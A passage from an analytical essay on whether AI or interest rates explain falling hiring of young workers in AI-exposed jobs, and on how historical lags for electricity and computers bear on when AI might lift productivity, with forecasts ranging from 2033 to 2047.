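Iscenko and Curto Millet think interest rates were the main cause. They analysed more than 238 million online job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. That was more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in 40 years. Many of these occupations are in technology, finance and professional services, where companies are sensitive to the cost of borrowing.

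They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to target young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups lose some people to the next age band but gain as many from the one below. In the advertisements, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel, as we would expect from a general freeze.

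Frank and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from monthly unemployment insurance records up to October 2025. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposure to AI appeared to have a large effect after November 2022 when they ignored interest rates, but the effect was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

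Their second source is a set of about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to enter the jobs most exposed to AI, and this shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. The shortfall also appeared in well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

However, the unemployment records are a poor test of the claim about young workers. People generally have to lose a job to appear in them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people were not getting hired. The LinkedIn evidence and the job advertisements are more serious objections because they measure hiring.

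Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers. They used an existing estimate of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates, and the gap stayed at 18 points after they accounted for it. In their data, the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. But the estimate relies on data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

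Critics have offered other explanations, including overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, 2026). The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they allow for remote work. It falls from 18 points to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. A weak job market for graduates, rather than AI, may therefore explain part of the gap. But AI could also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

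In their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that other factors probably explain at least some of the decline in AI-exposed jobs before 2024. When they compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. A start in 2024 also answers the objection that companies could not have reorganised around AI within months of ChatGPT's release.

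Moving the start of AI's effects to a later date, perhaps to be cautious, produces a more alarming forecast, because the same decline is then spread over less time. By October 2025 the decline within firms had reached about 16%. If it began in November 2022, it had grown by 5.5 points a year, and five more years at that pace would bring it to 43%. If it began in January 2024, it had grown by 9 points a year, and five more years would bring it to 62%. Neither projection is very reliable, because straight-line trends rarely last that long and the August 2026 version of the study found that the estimates within firms are sensitive to how the data are processed.

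Other data agree more on the direction than on the size. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds a sudden drop in the hiring of young workers relative to older ones in the same industries when ChatGPT was released, along with some shifts around the start of the pandemic. This is the best evidence for 2022 as the exact date, but it fits poorly with the within-firm results, which point to 2024, and with the vacancies, which point to early 2022.

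### The labour market as a whole

To look for wider disruption, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale tracked how the mix of occupations changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared this with similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, reports that the mix changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

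A standard way to measure a change in the mix of jobs is the dissimilarity index:

D(t) = ½ · Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|

Here sᵢ is occupation i's share of all workers, and time 0 is the chosen start. If one occupation falls from 10% to 8% of workers and another rises from 5% to 7%, D is 2 percentage points. The index is zero at the start by definition, so a trend that began earlier still counts as change since the start if it continues. A chart that begins with ChatGPT's release in 2022 will show the mix of occupations changing whether or not ChatGPT had any effect. The Budget Lab avoided this problem by also looking at the years before the release.

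Its findings are compatible with a real loss of jobs among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is about 0.6% of all employment. A measure of the whole economy could easily miss it, especially if older workers were gaining jobs. The researchers acknowledge that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

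Studies of firms that use AI would be more informative than studies of exposure to AI. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research from July 2026 that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where almost everyone used chatbots. They also cite an American study of companies that advertised jobs for generative-AI specialists. Starting in 2023, junior employment at those companies fell relative to other firms.

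### How much has AI added to productivity?

Bick and colleagues asked workers how many more hours they would have needed in the previous week without generative AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working time on average. Since about a quarter of workers were users, this equals 1.4% of all working time. Under a standard model of production, these savings imply a potential productivity gain of 1.1% at the rate of use in late 2024.

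The gain is a cumulative total, so its contribution to yearly growth depends on when it started. It adds about 0.55 percentage points a year if spread over the two years after ChatGPT's release, but 0.25 if spread over the nearly four and a half years after the release of GPT-3's API. If these rates continued for another eight years, until late 2032, the total gain would be 5.5% using the ChatGPT date and 3.1% using the GPT-3 date. ChatGPT's release is clearly the better starting date here because hardly anyone used generative AI at work in 2021, so including that year lowers the average growth rate without adding information.

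Both forecasts assume that people correctly judge how much time AI saves them and spend that time on more work. METR's mixed findings on how much AI helps programmers are a reason to doubt the first assumption. AI use has spread since 2024, and today's models can finish much longer tasks, so the old estimate is probably too low for 2026.

National statistics can't settle the matter yet. US productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so a half-point contribution from AI would be hard to see. The speed-up of the 1990s was about three times as large, with growth rising from roughly 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% in the following decade. Even so, a monitoring test on factory data needed about two to four years to detect it. A similar speed-up that began in 2026 might not be statistically clear until 2028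 or later, and one or two strong quarters before then would be little evidence of it.

### Electricity, computers and the start of growth

Economic historians have dated the start of several earlier technologies, and their choices have become a common guide to how long AI will take. *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, dates the eras of electricity and information technology from when the median industry, the one in the middle when industries are ranked by how much they use the technology, reached 1% adoption. This gave 1894 for electricity, around the time of the first large hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, and 1971 for information technology, the year of Intel's first microprocessor.

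One advantage of the rule is that it uses adoption data rather than a historian's judgment of what was important, but it works only in hindsight. In 1971 very few people could have known that the microprocessor, then a part for a desktop calculator, marked the start of an era.

Productivity rose much later in both cases. Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when computers were common in offices but had not visibly raised output. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew quickly through the 1920s.

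The delay came from having to redesign factories as well as buy motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners had to place machines near the shafts, often on several floors, and keep the whole system turning even when only a few machines were in use. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. These changes required new factories, and owners waited for the old ones to wear out before building them.

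Economists disagree about even the century in which modern economic growth began. Textbooks often date its start in England to the Industrial Revolution in the late 18th century, and some economists trace it to the political settlement of 1688. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson put the start at about 1600. They estimate that productivity did not grow before then, grew by about 2% per decade until 1800, and grew by about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

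The difficulty is that wages can rise without any improvement in productivity. When land is fixed, fewer workers means more land for each. In a simple version of their model, the real wage W depends on productivity A and the number of workers N:

W = constant · A / N^α

If α is 0.5, a plague that kills half the workers raises wages by 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41, even though productivity hasn't changed. Someone who looked only at wages could therefore mistake the effect of the Black Death for productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues use the plagues to estimate how wages respond to population, and attribute the remaining changes in wages to productivity.

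The study of young workers since 2020 has the same problem on a smaller scale, with a pandemic and interest rates in place of the plague. In England, growth started around 1600 and sped up around 1810, so the start of growth and the start of fast growth, which people often treat as one date, were about two centuries apart.

### Twenty-four years from when?

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the information technology era to 1971. US productivity growth revived about 24 years later, in about 1995. If AI takes as long, its productivity boom would come in 2036 counting from 2012, 2044 counting from 2020, 2046 counting from 2022 and 2048 counting from 2024. The choice of starting date moves the forecast by up to 12 years.

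But the 24 years also depend on the chosen start date. The table adds two other start dates for computers, 1951, when the US Census Bureau received the first commercial computer made in America, and 1981, the date the adoption study uses for the IBM PC.

| Start of the computer era | Years until 1995 | AI from 2012 | AI from 2020 | AI from 2022 | AI from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial computer, 1951 | 44 | 2056 | 2064 | 2066 | 2068 |
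| Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | 2036 | 2044 | 2046 | 2048 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | 2026 | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 |

Choosing a different starting date for computers moves the forecast by up to 30 years, far more than choosing a different one for AI. The end of the lag is also uncertain, with estimates of when productivity recovered ranging from 1990 to 1997. Even if the lag began in 1971, it could have lasted from 19 to 26 years.

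The lag for electricity also depends on the starting date. It is 26 years if counted from 1894 to 1920, close to the 24 for computers, but 38 if counted from Edison's power stations. Two technologies would be too few to establish a general law even if their lags matched. The comparison also includes only technologies that eventually raised productivity, because those that never did have no lag to measure.

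The forecast makes sense only if both starting dates mark the same kind of event. ChatGPT was the first generative AI product to reach a mass market, so its counterpart is the IBM PC, which gives a forecast of 2036. Pairing ChatGPT with the microprocessor gives 2046, but that compares a consumer product with a component. AlexNet is a better match for the microprocessor, since both showed engineers what was possible long before the public had a use for it, and that pair also gives 2036.

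GPT-3 is harder to place, but it was a little like the home computer kits that hobbyists bought in 1975, because programmers and enthusiasts could use it and most other people could not. The productivity revival came 20 years after those kits, so the same lag from 2020 would end in 2040. Jovanovic and Rousseau's own rule would probably date AI later than any of these events except perhaps ChatGPT, because hardly any industry made much use of generative AI before 2023. A 24-year lag from 2023 would end in 2047.

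The matched comparisons therefore put the boom between 2036 and 2047. The range is wide because people disagree about which past event AI's progress resembles, and better measurements of AI would do little to narrow it.

### Could the lag be shorter for AI?

Price and ease of use are the simplest reasons to expect a shorter lag. Bick and colleagues note that computers were expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while ChatGPT is free and needs no technical skill. It also runs on equipment most offices already own. When a company improves its model, users get the new version at once, whereas a factory owner in 1910 had to buy and install each new motor.

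In a rough estimate based on adoption, an earlier starting date gives a later productivity boom because it makes AI's spread look slower. Generative AI reached 62% of Americans three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about eight years to reach the same share. If the 24-year lag before a productivity boom shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 10 years, and the boom would come in 2033. If we count from GPT-3's API instead, adoption took almost six years, so the lag would be nearly 18 years and the boom would come in early 2038.

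David's history is a reason to distrust this estimate. Slow adoption was only part of the delay in the factories, because owners who had bought electric motors still waited years for most of the benefit. The published version of the adoption study estimates that people use generative AI in between 1% and 7% of American working hours. Much of today's use looks like the large electric motor turning the old shafts, with a worker using a chatbot to write the same report for the same manager in less time. Larger gains would probably require companies to reorganise their work around what AI can do.

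The Budget Lab's researchers expect the same and list obstacles, including privacy, legal liability and poor data. Rules add further delay in medicine, law and finance. In radiology, for example, they write that AI can already outperform doctors at some of the work, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. Reorganising may lower measured productivity for a while, since a company pays staff to redesign its work before the new system produces anything.

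There are signs that this stage has begun. According to the Budget Lab's researchers, Anthropic's chatbot was helping a person with a task in about half of its conversations, but 77% of business use of the company's API was automation. These businesses had built AI into their own systems, which is closer to giving each machine its own motor.

The best argument for a short lag is that AI might do the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not design a factory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, test that software and rewrite it when a better model comes out. If agents can take over whole jobs as they stand, companies could gain a great deal before they reorganise, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Time horizons matter here because an agent that can work reliably for a month needs much less supervision than one that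 can complete only two-hour tasks and needs a person to divide up the work.

But the slow steps may be those that involve other people. Someone has to decide who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake, persuade a regulator, renegotiate contracts and retrain or dismiss staff. Faster progress in AI does little to speed up these steps, and may delay them if managers expect next year's model to make this year's redesign obsolete. A forecaster who thinks these steps are the bottleneck should keep a lag of a decade or more, regardless of when rapid AI progress began.
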